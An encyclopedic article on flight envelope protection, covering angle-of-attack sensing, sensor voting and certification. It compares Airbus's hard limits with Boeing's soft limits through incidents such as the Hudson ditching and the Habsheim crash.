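# Flight envelope protection and the authority of automation over pilots

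## How flight computers limit what a pilot can do

Flight envelope protection is a set of automatic flight control functions that discourage or prevent a pilot from flying an aircraft outside the conditions in which it is safe. Software compares the aircraft's speed, attitude and airflow with stored limits, and near a limit it changes how the pilot's controls behave. Airbus brought this protection to airliners with the A320, which entered service in 1988, and Boeing followed with the 777 in 1995. Pilots cannot exceed Airbus's limits while the system works normally. Boeing's limits make the controls heavier, but a pilot can push through them by using more force.

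The difference matters because the software depends on sensors, which can fail. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999), a position paper from the Air Line Pilots Association, a large North American pilots' union, says that protection systems in general tend to improve accident rates, citing Airbus. It adds that these systems have occasionally contributed to accidents, in which the crew often could not counter them. Pilots and manufacturers still disagree about whether the pilot or the computer should prevail when they conflict and only seconds remain.

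### The flight envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speed, angle of attack, attitude and load within which it can fly safely. An aircraft can leave that range by stalling, flying too fast, banking too steeply or manoeuvring so hard that it overloads its structure, and one of these can lead to another.

A wing makes lift by meeting the oncoming air at an angle, called the angle of attack (AOA). Lift grows with this angle up to a critical value, beyond which the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface and lift falls away. This is an aerodynamic stall, and it has nothing to do with the engines. In steady level flight, a slower aircraft needs a larger angle to carry its weight. Pilots therefore learn their stall limits as speeds, although each speed holds for only one load.

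*Part 25—Airworthiness Standards* (eCFR, 1964), the US design rules for airliners, defines load factor as the aerodynamic force at right angles to the aircraft's length, divided by the aircraft's weight. In level flight the load factor is 1 g. At 2 g the wings carry twice the aircraft's weight and everyone aboard feels twice as heavy. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight stalls at about 170 knots in a 2 g pull-up.

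Banking has the same effect, because the lift points partly sideways and the aircraft needs more of it to hold height. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the load factor is 1/cos φ, which is about 1.15 g at 30 degrees, 2 g at 60 degrees and 2.5 g at 66 degrees.

That last figure is also the usual structural limit for an airliner. The rules set the minimum design load factor at 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000), where W is the maximum takeoff weight in pounds, but never below 2.5. The formula falls to 2.5 at 50,000 pounds, and most jet airliners weigh more than that. The structure must withstand loads up to this limit without harmful permanent deformation. Designers then multiply the limit load by 1.5, and the structure must hold that load for at least three seconds without failing. An airliner designed for 2.5 g should therefore survive about 3.75 g, though it may be permanently bent.

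Each airliner has a maximum operating speed, which pilots read in knots at lower altitudes and as a Mach number (a fraction of the speed of sound) at higher ones. Flying faster causes heavier air loads, buffeting and, close to the speed of sound, shock waves that can make the controls less effective. The rules require a speed margin for upsets. In one calculation, the aircraft starts at its design cruising speed, flies for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, and is then pulled out at 1.5 g. The margin must cover the speed gained during this manoeuvre. At high altitude, the minimum and maximum safe speeds are close together, in a region pilots used to call the coffin corner.

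### How a vane measures angle of attack

The usual AOA sensor is a vane, a small symmetrical wing on the outside of the fuselage that swivels in the airflow like a weathercock. The vane turns a shaft, and a potentiometer converts the rotation into an electrical signal. Campbell (2019), in *A Review of Angle-of-Attack Display Research From 1958–2014*, lists several sources of error: the vane's position on the fuselage, small manufacturing asymmetries, airflow disturbance from its mounting, and bending under load. An air data computer corrects for these effects and sends the angle to other systems.

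Few airline pilots ever see a reading of the angle of attack (AOA), and US rules do not require airliners to display it. Pilots infer it by subtracting the angle of the flight path from the angle of the nose. If the nose points 5 degrees above the horizon while the aircraft descends at 3 degrees, the AOA is roughly 8 degrees. A pilot can check attitude by looking out of the window, but nothing outside shows where the air is coming from. Boeing has offered an AOA gauge as an option on some models, and Airbus has on the A340. The gauge shows the vane's reading, even when that reading is wrong.

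It isn't clear that angle-of-attack (AOA) indicators would help much. Campbell found very little research on their use in airliners. One of the few studies, from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, found no measurable benefit. But a search of NASA's database of safety reports turned up eight incidents in which crews had used an AOA indicator to recover from a stall or to check a failed airspeed display.

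The critical angle of attack changes with flap position, ice on the wing and Mach number, so a stall warning needs more data than the angle-of-attack vane provides. On most Boeing aircraft, the warning threshold depends on Mach number, which is calculated from pressure probe readings. A fault in those probes can make the stall warning erratic even when the vane is working correctly.

### Shakers and pushers

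Automatic systems acted on the pilot's controls before computers flew airliners. A stick shaker warns the pilot by vibrating the control wheel when the angle of attack passes a safe threshold, as Flying's *How it Works* explains. If the pilot does not respond, a stick pusher forces the wheel forward, moving the elevator to lower the nose whether or not the pilot agrees.

Manufacturers fit stick pushers to aircraft that behave badly in a stall. In a deep stall, for example, slow, turbulent air from the wing flows over a high-mounted tail and makes the elevator ineffective. On 22 October 1963, a prototype of the BAC One-Eleven, a British jet with rear-mounted engines and its horizontal tail on top of the fin, entered a stable stall of this kind, and its controls no longer had any effect. Flying's *Deep Stall Aerodynamics* describes how it hit the ground near the village of Chicklade in south-west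 England with its wings level, dropping fast and with little forward speed, killing everyone aboard.

A stick pusher that acts on a faulty signal is itself a hazard. On some early designs the crew could not switch it off, and the Air Line Pilots Association reports that pilots had to use excessive force to hold the control wheel back against a faulty pusher. Later aircraft let the crew disable it. On the Embraer EMB-145, a single button on the control wheel disables the pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim together.

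### Fly-by-wire, the elevator and the stabilizer

In older aircraft, the pilot's controls move the control surfaces through cables, pulleys and hydraulic valves. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's inputs into electrical commands. *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, explains that mechanical controls let the pilot feel the air loads on the surfaces but do not prevent a stall or an overspeed, whereas a computer can limit how far the surfaces move. The rules the computers use to turn inputs into movements are called control laws. A fly-by-wire aircraft has several sets of them, and simpler ones take over as equipment fails.

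Most of the cases that follow concern pitch, the movement of the nose up or down. Two surfaces on the tail control it. The elevator, a hinged section along the rear edge of the horizontal tail, responds quickly to the pilot's push or pull. The stabilizer is the large surface in front of the elevator, and on most airliners the whole surface can tilt slowly. Tilting it, which pilots call trimming, sets the nose attitude that the aircraft holds without any force on the controls.

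The stabilizer and the elevator both change the lift of the tail, at nearly the same distance from the aircraft's centre of gravity, so they can cancel each other. The change in tail force is roughly proportional to *a·i + b·e*, where *i* is the movement of the stabilizer and *e* that of the elevator, in degrees. The factor *a* is larger than *b* because moving the stabilizer changes the angle of the entire surface to the airflow, while the elevator moves only the rear part. If, for illustration, *a* is twice *b*, then 7 degrees of nose-down stabilizer uses up 14 degrees of nose-up elevator, and an elevator with 20 degrees of nose-up travel has 6 left for other nose-up commands. On an aircraft with a control column, the force needed usually grows as the elevator moves further and the speed rises, so the pilot may not be strong enough to move the elevator to its stop.

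Part 25 requires manufacturers to demonstrate only a limited version of this conflict. The test starts with the aircraft out of trim by the amount produced by three seconds of trim movement at the normal rate, or by the most the autopilot can hold in fast cruise, whichever is greater. The aircraft must then remain controllable between −1 g and 2.5 g. At the highest speed of the flight-test programme, the pilot must still be able to produce a 1.5 g recovery with no more than 125 pounds (57 kilograms) of force on the controls. Trim that runs for ten seconds can take the aircraft well beyond the conditions this test covers.

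### Authority, limits and override

In flight control, authority means both how far a pilot or an automatic system can move a control surface and whose command prevails when the two conflict. With a hard limit, the computer's command prevails. While the protection is active, the pilot cannot exceed the limit with the normal controls, however far back they pull the stick. A soft limit triggers warnings and increases the control force, but the pilot can exceed it by pulling or pushing harder. An override lets the pilot cancel the automatic function. Examples are the Embraer's button and a guarded switch on the 777 that disconnects its main flight computers.

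Hard limits have advantages. The Air Line Pilots Association, which mostly argues against them, concedes that a protected aircraft lets the pilot manoeuvre aggressively without fear of stalling or breaking it. Hard limits can also save weight, because Part 25 allows a manufacturer to design for lower manoeuvring loads if features of the aircraft make it impossible to exceed them in flight.

The union objects that a designer who prevents the pilot's errors may replace them with his own. It gives the example of a monitor in the Airbus A300 that triggered a reset when the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. The designers had assumed that no A300 would ever roll that fast, but one did during an upset, and its pilots temporarily lost all their cockpit displays.

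The F-16 fighter is a closer parallel because it had hard limits. It could enter a deep stall that its designers had not predicted, and the flight computer left the pilot too little control to recover. The pilot could only eject until engineers added a manual override.

It is less clear how much authority the union wanted instead. In its paper, the union says that authority need not include the ability to endanger the aircraft's structure, but it also asks whether a pilot in a dire emergency should be free to exceed the aircraft's limits.

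### Three sensors and a vote

The A300 and the F-16 went wrong because of things their designers had not foreseen. A protection can also go wrong because its inputs are false. The standard defence is redundancy, which *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines as having more than one independent means of performing a function. Typically, three sensors measure the same quantity, and the computer compares their readings to produce one value, a process engineers call voting.

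The simplest method averages the three angle-of-attack (AOA) readings, and another takes the middle one. The following four invented situations assume a protection that lowers the nose whenever the AOA passes 10 degrees.

| Situation | True AOA | Three readings | Average | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vanes healthy | 5.0° | 4.9°, 5.0°, 5.2° | 5.0° | 5.0° |
| One vane stuck high | 5.0° | 4.9°, 5.2°, 21.0° | 10.4° | 5.2° |
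| Two vanes stuck low, wing near the stall | 12.0° | 4.0°, 4.1°, 12.0° | 6.7° | 4.1° |
| Two vanes stuck high | 5.0° | 5.0°, 20.0°, 20.3° | 15.1° | 20.0° |

If a flight computer averages three angle-of-attack readings, a third of any single sensor's error carries into the result. One vane stuck at 21 degrees is then enough to make the computer push a healthy aircraft's nose down. If the computer uses the middle reading instead, the size of the error does not matter, because as long as the other two readings are right, the middle one is either one of them or lies between them.

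Both methods fail when two of the three sensors give wrong readings that agree. If two vanes are stuck low, the protection stays idle while the wing approaches a stall. If two are stuck high, it lowers the nose unnecessarily, and if the limit is hard, the pilot cannot raise it again with the stick. Many systems also switch off a sensor that differs too much from the others, and in these cases they would switch off the only good one. Two vanes that fail in opposite directions do less harm. If the true angle is 5 degrees, for example, readings of 1, 5 and 21 degrees still give a middle value of 5. With only two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but has no majority to show which one is wrong, and with one sensor it has nothing to compare.

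Envelope protection therefore depends on the sensors failing independently, which they don't always do. The union's paper repeats a Boeing flight-test director's remark that lightning strikes had welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes in place. The account is second-hand but plausible, and ice or a shared maintenance error could also disable both vanes. For certification, the FAA counts failures with a common cause as a single failure.

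A computer can also stop using data it cannot reconcile. SKYbrary describes how an Airbus A330 with faults in two air data units switches to a simpler control law and loses some of its protections. The 777's envelope protection also shuts off when its flight computers lose essential information. Control then returns to the pilot, often when the cockpit instruments are least reliable.

### How rare a failure must be

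Certification rules match the severity of a failure to how often it may happen. The FAA's guidance gives these classes and figures.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or extra workload, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
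| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to be reliable, or a few serious or fatal injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

Under a standard of one failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one such failure about every 67 years. No test programme could confirm such a low rate directly, so engineers calculate it by combining the probabilities of individual failures. If each of two independent sensors has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 10⁻¹⁰. This multiplication is invalid if a single cause can make both sensors fail, which is one reason for a separate rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability.

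The severity class that engineers assign to a failure often depends on what they expect the crew to do. A nose-down command may be a nuisance if the pilot cancels it at once but fatal if nobody does. The FAA asks manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognize the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time, but it does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the pilot responds as expected, so only the equipment has to meet a limit on its failure rate. The current guidance tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew does not respond as expected, and to change the task or the system where necessary.

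### The time a pilot needs

A flight control computer repeats its calculations many times a second and can move a control surface almost as soon as a reading crosses a threshold. A surprised pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and choose a response, which takes seconds.

Engine failure is among the most rehearsed emergencies in airline flying, and it is easy to recognize because the nose swings to one side. Even so, under Part 25, designers may not assume that the pilot starts correcting sooner than two seconds after the failure. A false AOA reading is harder to diagnose, because the stick shaker and a dropping nose can mean either that the aircraft is about to stall and the pilot should let the nose fall, or that a sensor has failed and the pilot should pull back.

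When a pilot hesitates to correct a false automatic command, each second of delay loses more height than the one before. Suppose a false reading makes the flight computer push an aircraft from level flight into a 0 g descent, and the pilot then pulls out at the full 2.5 g. Ignoring the tilt of the flight path, the aircraft loses about 8*t*² metres in total, where *t* is the delay in seconds before the pull begins. It loses about 33 metres if the delay is two seconds and about 200 metres if it is five. Both figures assume that the automatic command stops as soon as the pilot starts to pull.

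## The Airbus A320: limits the pilot cannot exceed

The A320 is a twin-engined airliner for short and medium distances. It was the first airliner whose computers enforced limits on angle of attack, load factor, speed, pitch and bank together. Its pilots fly with a sidestick, a short lever beside the seat.

The idea owed much to Bernard Ziegler, a test pilot who became Airbus's head of engineering. *A Tribute to Bernard Ziegler* (Malinge, 2021) describes his conviction that fly-by-wire protection would make loss of control in flight much rarer, and the sceptics he had to win over. Ziegler told the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal that Airbus fitted an older A300 with a sidestick and the A320's planned control laws, then invited airlines to send pilots to try it. He said every one of them liked it, though he had a stake in the system's success. He compared the system to a coach and horses,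 in which the horses follow the road by themselves and the coachman uses the reins only when there is a choice to make.

Airbus also argued that the limits help ordinary pilots in an emergency. John Lauber, who ran the company's safety office in Washington, told Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, that an airline pilot may go through a career rarely exceeding 1.25 g, so few have practised flying close to the limits. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside has to pull up hard enough to miss it without stalling. In an Airbus the pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers find the best angle of attack, retract the speed brakes and apply takeoff thrust. Lauber said that pilots lose less height this way than when they judge the pull themselves. He rejected the override button that the Air Line Pilots Association wanted, because nobody had data on which to base training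 for it.

### What the sidestick commands

Normal law is the set of rules that applies when everything works. In flight, moving the stick fore and aft commands a load factor, and the computers move the elevator by whatever amount produces it. A centred stick commands 1 g and a stick fully back commands 2.5 g. The relation is proportional, so a stick halfway back gives about 1.75 g whether the aircraft flies at 200 knots or 300.

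The computers also trim the stabilizer, so the pilot feels no change in force when the aircraft slows down or extends its flaps. According to SKYbrary, whose description is based on the larger A330, this automatic trim stops when the angle of attack becomes too high, the load factor passes 1.3 g or the bank passes 33 degrees. The pilot then has to keep pulling to hold the nose up.

Automatic trim removes a warning that the aircraft is losing speed. In a conventional aircraft that is slowing down, the nose tends to drop and the pilot has to pull harder and harder to hold height. In an A320 with the stick centred, the computers keep raising the nose to maintain 1 g, and the stick feels the same throughout. On its own, this control law would fly the aircraft into a stall, so the protection against high angles of attack makes up for the missing warning.

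The other protections work as follows. The main limits are the same on the A320 and the A330.

| Protection | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 2.5 g, or 2 g with flaps extended | Pulling further does not tighten the manoeuvre |
| Pitch | 30° nose up, 15° nose down | The nose stops there, even with the stick held over |
| Bank | 67° with the stick held fully to one side | If the pilot lets go beyond 33°, the aircraft rolls back to 33° |
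| High speed | Slightly above the maximum operating speed | The computers raise the nose and reduce the pilot's nose-down authority; the autopilot disconnects |

The 67-degree bank limit is consistent with the 2.5 g load limit, because a level turn at that bank needs slightly more than 2.5 g. A steeper bank would therefore be of little use to a pilot trying to hold height. When the high-speed or high-angle-of-attack protection is active, the maximum bank falls to 45 degrees. In an overspeed, the aircraft rolls back to wings level if the pilot releases the stick, because a banked aircraft with its nose down tends to tighten into a spiral and gain more speed.

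### Three thresholds before the stall

Airbus names its angle-of-attack thresholds after alpha, the engineering symbol for that angle. In ordinary flight the angle of attack stays below all of them because the crew flies no slower than the lowest selectable speed, which is marked on the airspeed display and leaves a margin above the stall.

If the aircraft gets slower than that, it first reaches alpha-prot, where the stick begins to command an angle of attack instead of a load factor. The aircraft settles at alpha-prot if the stick is centred and goes to alpha-max, a slightly larger angle still below the stall, if the stick is fully back. If alpha-prot were 12 degrees and alpha-max 17, a stick halfway back would give 14.5. The autopilot disconnects one degree past alpha-prot.

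Alpha-floor is between these two angles. When the aircraft reaches it, the automatic throttle sets full takeoff thrust, whatever the position of the thrust levers. Crews can switch this function off. Without it, an aircraft held at alpha-max with its engines idling will not stall but will sink, because the wing cannot carry its full weight at that speed.

A pilot leaves the high-angle-of-attack protection by pushing the stick more than halfway forward, or by pushing it less far for at least a second once the angle of attack is below alpha-max. Below alpha-prot, keeping the stick centred for half a second is enough. This protection takes priority over all the others, even when the angle-of-attack reading is wrong.

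### When normal law gives way

Alternate law and direct law are the levels below normal law. The computers switch to one of them automatically when they lose equipment or data that normal law needs. SKYbrary's list for the A330 includes these causes and effects (inertial units measure attitude and acceleration).

| Law | Some of the causes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate law 1 | Fault in one elevator or one air data unit; lost flap or slat position sensor | Load factor and bank limits; no pitch limit; a nose-down tendency at low speed and a spoken stall warning in place of the stall protection |
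| Alternate law 2 | Both engines flamed out; faults in two air data units or two inertial units | Load factor limit; no bank limit; in some cases no low-speed or high-speed functions |
| Direct law | Failure of all three inertial units or all three primary flight computers; faults in both elevators | No protections; the stick moves the surfaces directly and the pilot trims by hand |

If all the flight computers fail temporarily, the crew can hold the aircraft roughly level with the mechanical trim wheel and the rudder pedals while they restart the computers.

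Airbus states that normal law's protections remain after any single system failure and may be lost only after certain combinations of failures. This conflicts with SKYbrary's list, in which a single elevator fault is enough to lose them. Differences between models may explain part of the discrepancy.

Pilots have no ordinary control for choosing a simpler control law, and Evans points out that Airbus provides no single switch that gives them direct control. To disable a protection, the crew has to recognize that it is at fault, then know which air data units or computers the protection depends on and switch them off.

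### What regulators required of the limits

US airworthiness rules did not cover an airliner whose computers overrule its pilot. When the rules do not cover a design feature, the FAA writes special conditions, extra requirements that apply only to that model. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the A320 took effect on 15 December 1988 and were meant to make the aircraft as safe as one that met Part 25 in the usual way. *The Certification Challenge of the High Technology Aircraft of the 1990's*, a paper on that process, counts about 25 conditions. They covered the limits on angle of attack, load factor and speed, as well as flight without normal electrical power and handling in the backup laws.

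One condition benefited Airbus. When Airbus added large wingtip devices to the A320 family, the FAA (2012) recalled that the original conditions had revised Part 25's dive-speed requirement, which provides the speed margin for upsets, because the computers would resist the overspeed. The protection therefore became part of the case that the structure was strong enough.

By the time of the A380, the conditions (Federal Register, 2006) required limits to come in smoothly and to leave the pilot able to change the aircraft's path, speed and attitude as needed. They also said that a failure in the flight control system, including a failed sensor, must not restrict the aircraft so tightly that the pilot could no longer manoeuvre it safely. The crew had to receive an alert if a failure changed the limits, unless that failure was extremely improbable. "Extremely improbable" corresponds to the one-in-a-billion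 class of failures, so the argument about whether sensors fail independently applies here too.

Thirty-five years after the A320 entered service, the FAA was still handling these systems as exceptions to its ordinary rules. Its *Special Conditions* for the A321neo XLR, a recent long-range version, include a general set for envelope protection. In another set for the same aircraft, the FAA explains that its standards are based on stick shakers and pushers, and are inadequate for a system that limits the angle of attack and automatically advances the throttles.

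### An unnoticed loss of speed near Paris

*Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes an incident on 20 July 2012 in which an Air France A321 was descending towards Paris on autopilot. The A321 is a stretched A320.

A computer fault had made the speed brakes unavailable. Hoping to descend faster, the captain pulled the thrust levers to idle. The engines were already idling, so this did not speed up the descent, but it disconnected the automatic throttle. The captain did not announce the change, and the copilot did not notice it. When the aircraft levelled off at 4,000 feet with the engines still at idle, the autopilot could hold that height only by raising the nose, and the speed began to fall. The controller then reported another aircraft ahead. Both pilots looked outside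 for it, and for about thirty seconds neither checked the airspeed.

The autopilot disconnected at 177 knots, 26 knots below the lowest selectable speed. The captain added thrust within two seconds, but he also pulled the stick back for about ten seconds because he was determined not to lose height. The speed fell to 172 knots and the aircraft sank 160 feet before the engines took effect. As it climbed away, he pushed the stick forward for about three seconds to counter the nose-up effect of the thrust, which switched off the protection without his knowing. The flight landed normally.

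Pulling back at low speed can stall an aircraft. In this incident, the computers kept the angle of attack below the stall while the captain pulled back, and the BEA found that they also limited the loss of height. This is the strongest kind of support a single incident can give for a hard limit, because the captain's mistake did no harm.

The protection also rescued the aircraft late, from a situation that automation had helped to create. The autopilot had let the speed fall to hold height, and no sound alerted the crew until the autopilot disconnected. The spoken low-energy warning works only with the flaps extended and below 2,000 feet. The captain saw that the speed was in the coloured band on his display, but did not connect this with the protection. Under the procedure in Airbus's manuals, pilots leave the protection quickly by lowering the nose and adding thrust, but the guidance bars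 on his display were still showing a pitch-up command. The BEA recommended that European regulators require low-speed warnings in every phase of flight and improve training on the protection.

### US Airways 1549: a flare cut short

On 15 January 2009, an A320 that had just taken off from New York's LaGuardia airport hit a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Normal law was still working, and the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, examined what the envelope protection did in the last seconds of the flight.

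For most of the glide the aircraft flew at or just below the lowest selectable speed, and in the last 200 feet it flew 15 to 19 knots below that speed. An automatic voice should have warned the crew, but 15 ground-proximity alerts sounded in the last 300 feet. Airbus had given those alerts priority, which probably silenced the speed warning. The high-angle protection was active from 150 feet down.

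Below 100 feet, Sullenberger gradually pulled the stick back to flare, raising the nose to slow the descent before touchdown. In the last 50 feet he had it against its rear stop. Alpha-max was an angle of attack of 17.5 degrees, but the aircraft touched down at between 13 and 14, leaving about 3.5 degrees unused.

A further term in the control law weakened the aircraft's nose-up response to the captain's pull, according to the NTSB performance study quoted in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe. While the protection is active, this term damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly climbs and slows, then descends and speeds up. The aircraft hit the water at 125 knots, descending at 750 feet per minute with its nose 9.5 degrees up. Airbus's ditching procedure called for about 11 degrees and as little descent as possible.

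According to the NTSB, the protection let Sullenberger pull fully back on the sidestick without risking a stall, which at that height could have been fatal, but it also reduced the aircraft's response to his input. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a page on the lessons of the accident, says more bluntly that the protection "inhibited the flare".

It is hard to tell how much those 3.5 degrees would have softened the landing, because a larger angle also adds drag. The NTSB traced the hard touchdown mainly to the low airspeed, which it attributed partly to stress and workload. The manoeuvre was difficult in any case. In simulator tests, pilots who knew that the engines would fail met Airbus's touchdown targets in only one of 12 attempts. Because of the weakened response, full back stick does not always produce the maximum angle of attack. Airbus's training had left this out, and the board recommended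 that airlines teach it to A320 pilots.

### Habsheim and the disputed elevator

The same question had arisen in the A320's first fatal crash. On 26 June 1988, Air France was demonstrating a three-day-old A320 at an air display at Habsheim, in eastern France, with 136 people aboard. Captain Michel Asseline planned to fly past at 100 feet, as slowly as the protection allowed. He intended to have alpha-floor switched off because it would have pushed the engines to full thrust and spoiled the slow pass.

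The aircraft came in at about 30 feet with its engines idling. A forest with trees about 40 feet high stood at the end of the runway, but the crew's airport map did not show it. The crew applied full power at 122 knots, with the nose 15 degrees up, and the aircraft struck the treetops four or five seconds later. Three passengers died in the fire.

The French investigators found that the engines had accelerated as quickly as their certification required. They blamed the crash on the very low height, the low speed, the idling engines and the late application of power. A court convicted Asseline and four others of involuntary manslaughter.

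Asseline maintained that the engines had responded too slowly and that the elevator had moved the wrong way when he pulled the stick back. In *Case Study Air France 296*, a pilot's review of the accident, Albright reports that the flight recorder showed the elevator moving nose-down while the stick was back. Investigators repeated the manoeuvre in another aircraft and attributed the movement to the stall protection. Albright's source is a television documentary that he considers sympathetic to the captain, so this evidence is second-hand. Asseline's supporters also alleged that someone had removed four seconds from the cockpit recording. Airbus replied that the supporters' expert had misread a recorder signal when lining up two tapes.

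The elevator claim does not contradict the official account. An aircraft that slow and that nose-high would have been in angle-of-attack protection, where the computers can lower the elevator to stay below alpha-max. More nose-up elevator would have made things worse beyond the stall. The chief investigator argued that by preventing a stall, the computers had let the aircraft settle into the trees under control, and that this was why nearly everyone survived.

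It is less certain whether a higher angle of attack, still short of the stall, would have helped. The Hudson landing showed that the control law can hold back a few usable degrees, and at Habsheim the treetops were perhaps ten feet above the aircraft. But nobody has shown that those degrees were available at Habsheim or that they would have lifted the aircraft clear, and the added drag would have come before the engines had built up thrust. Albright blames both the captain and the aircraft. More of the blame seems to belong to the plan, which used up the margin of height, speed and thrust before the computers affected the outcome.

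### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus relies on accident statistics to show how often a protection prevents an accident. Individual accidents cannot show this, because most flights on which a protection prevents one end normally and are never investigated. The company's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and navigation computers, and the fourth, from 1988, introduced fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection.

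| Ten-year average to 2025, per million flights | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The protections target loss of control in flight, and Airbus puts the fourth generation's rate of fatal accidents of this type 91% below the third's. Airbus' *Accident Rates*, a companion web page, reports an 89% reduction in aircraft lost this way and no fatal case in the fourth generation in the last decade. Fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025. Malinge gave the third generation's rate in 2021 as 0.07 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights. At that rate, 293 million flights would have produced about 20 such accidents, compared with about two at a rate 91% lower, a difference too large for chance to be a good explanation.

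It is unclear how much of the gap comes from envelope protection, because newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways, and the airlines that fly them may differ too. Airbus itself attributes part of the fall in accident rates to training, regulation and safety culture. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, citing the airlines' trade association, reports no loss-of-control accidents in the industry in 2025, so older types had none either.

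Airbus's figures also depend on how it counts accidents. Its loss-of-control category leaves out accidents caused mainly by a system failure, so a crash in which a faulty protection forced the nose down could appear in another category. The figures cover only flights carrying passengers, cargo or mail, so they omit the A320 that stalled off the French coast during an acceptance flight in 2008, killing seven people, after water had frozen in its angle-of-attack sensors. The figures for the last decade also exclude Air France 447, a fourth-generation aircraft that crashed in 2009 after losing normal law.

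The comparison is good evidence that fly-by-wire aircraft with envelope protection lose control less often than their predecessors, but it does not separate the effect of Airbus's hard limits from that of Boeing's approach. Airbus aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025, but Airbus also puts Boeing's 777 and 787 in that generation, and their pilots can push through the limits. The third generation, meanwhile, includes the 737 MAX, which crashed twice because of an automatic function that older 737s did not have.

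## The Boeing 777: limits the pilot can push through

The 777 is a large twin-engine, long-haul airliner. IEEE Spectrum (1995) called it the first US-built airliner to rely completely on fly-by-wire controls, but its cockpit would have looked familiar to any Boeing pilot. Each pilot has rudder pedals and a control column with a wheel on top, much as in the 747-400, whose controls are mechanical.

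*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, explains that the resemblance was deliberate because the designers wanted the new system to match pilots' past training and experience. In the summer of 1992, Boeing tested the control laws on a modified 757. The copilot's controls worked through the new laws, while the captain's kept their mechanical connections. Pilots from Boeing, the airlines and the regulators flew the plane.

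The 777's controls are familiar to pilots, but the aircraft depends heavily on its computers. The computers react much faster than an alert pilot, which allowed Boeing to fit smaller control surfaces than a conventional airliner of that size would need.

### Protection and limiting

Bartley distinguishes two things that most writers, Airbus included, call envelope protection. In his usage, "envelope protection" deters the pilot from going past a set limit but does not prevent it (a soft limit), while "envelope limiting" prevents it (a hard limit). According to Bartley, every protective function on the 777 is a soft limit, which the pilot can exceed.

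At low speed, a given pull on the column produces a given rate of pitch. At high speed, it produces a given load factor, as on the A320. Boeing added a term that ties the aircraft to a reference speed. The computers lower the nose when the aircraft is below this speed and raise it when the aircraft is above it.

Suppose a pilot has trimmed a 777 for 250 knots and the speed drops to 230. The nose starts to go down, and the pilot has to pull back on the column to hold height. Pressing the trim switches on the wheel sets a new reference speed of 230 knots, so the pilot no longer has to pull. Boeing thus kept the pull as a warning of falling speed, which the A320's automatic trim removes. Unlike on older aircraft, extending the flaps or landing gear does not upset the trim.

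The low-speed and high-speed protections work by refusing to trim any further.

| Protection | Where it starts | What the pilot feels | If the pilot lets go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | About 35° | The wheel pushes back against the turn | The aircraft rolls back to within 30° |
| Stall | The minimum manoeuvring speed, some way above the stall | Trimming no longer relieves the pull, which gets heavier near the stall | The nose drops and the aircraft speeds up |
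| Overspeed | The maximum operating speed | Trimming no longer relieves the push | The nose rises and the aircraft slows down |

Bartley says that the extra force is significant but gives no figure for it. At the bank limit, an electric motor turns the wheel back, and the pilot has to overpower the motor to keep turning. A contributor to the forum thread *B777 Flight Envelope Protections* says the system won't stop a pilot who insists on overbanking or stalling the aircraft.

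Investigators saw this when they re-created a turn made by Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, a 777 that disappeared in March 2014. Fear of Landing's *MH370 Report* describes a turn at 35 degrees of bank and 250 knots. Bank warnings sounded several times and the stick shaker started about halfway round, but one pilot could still complete the turn alone.

Bank protection is useful mainly when a crew has lost track of the aircraft's attitude. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US safety partnership, asks manufacturers in its safety measure *SE202* to include it on new fly-by-wire airliners. The team had studied 18 loss-of-control accidents and incidents and identified excessive bank as one of the problems. A 777 returns to a moderate bank when a distracted pilot lets go of the wheel, but not when a disoriented pilot, sure that the turn is correct, turns the wheel harder.

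Bartley's list of protections doesn't include a limit on load factor. The column gets heavier as the speed rises, which discourages a violent pull, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed 2.5 g.

The computers also help in ways that have little to do with limits. When one engine loses power, they apply rudder as soon as the difference in thrust exceeds about 10% of an engine's rated thrust. They do this at any speed above 80 knots, including during the takeoff roll.

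### Linked columns

A mechanical linkage joins the two pilots' controls, so when one pilot pulls, the other's column moves too. While the autopilot is flying, motors move the columns, wheels and pedals to match its commands. Boeing calls this back-driving. A pilot can see or feel the column move when the autopilot raises the nose, without looking at a display.

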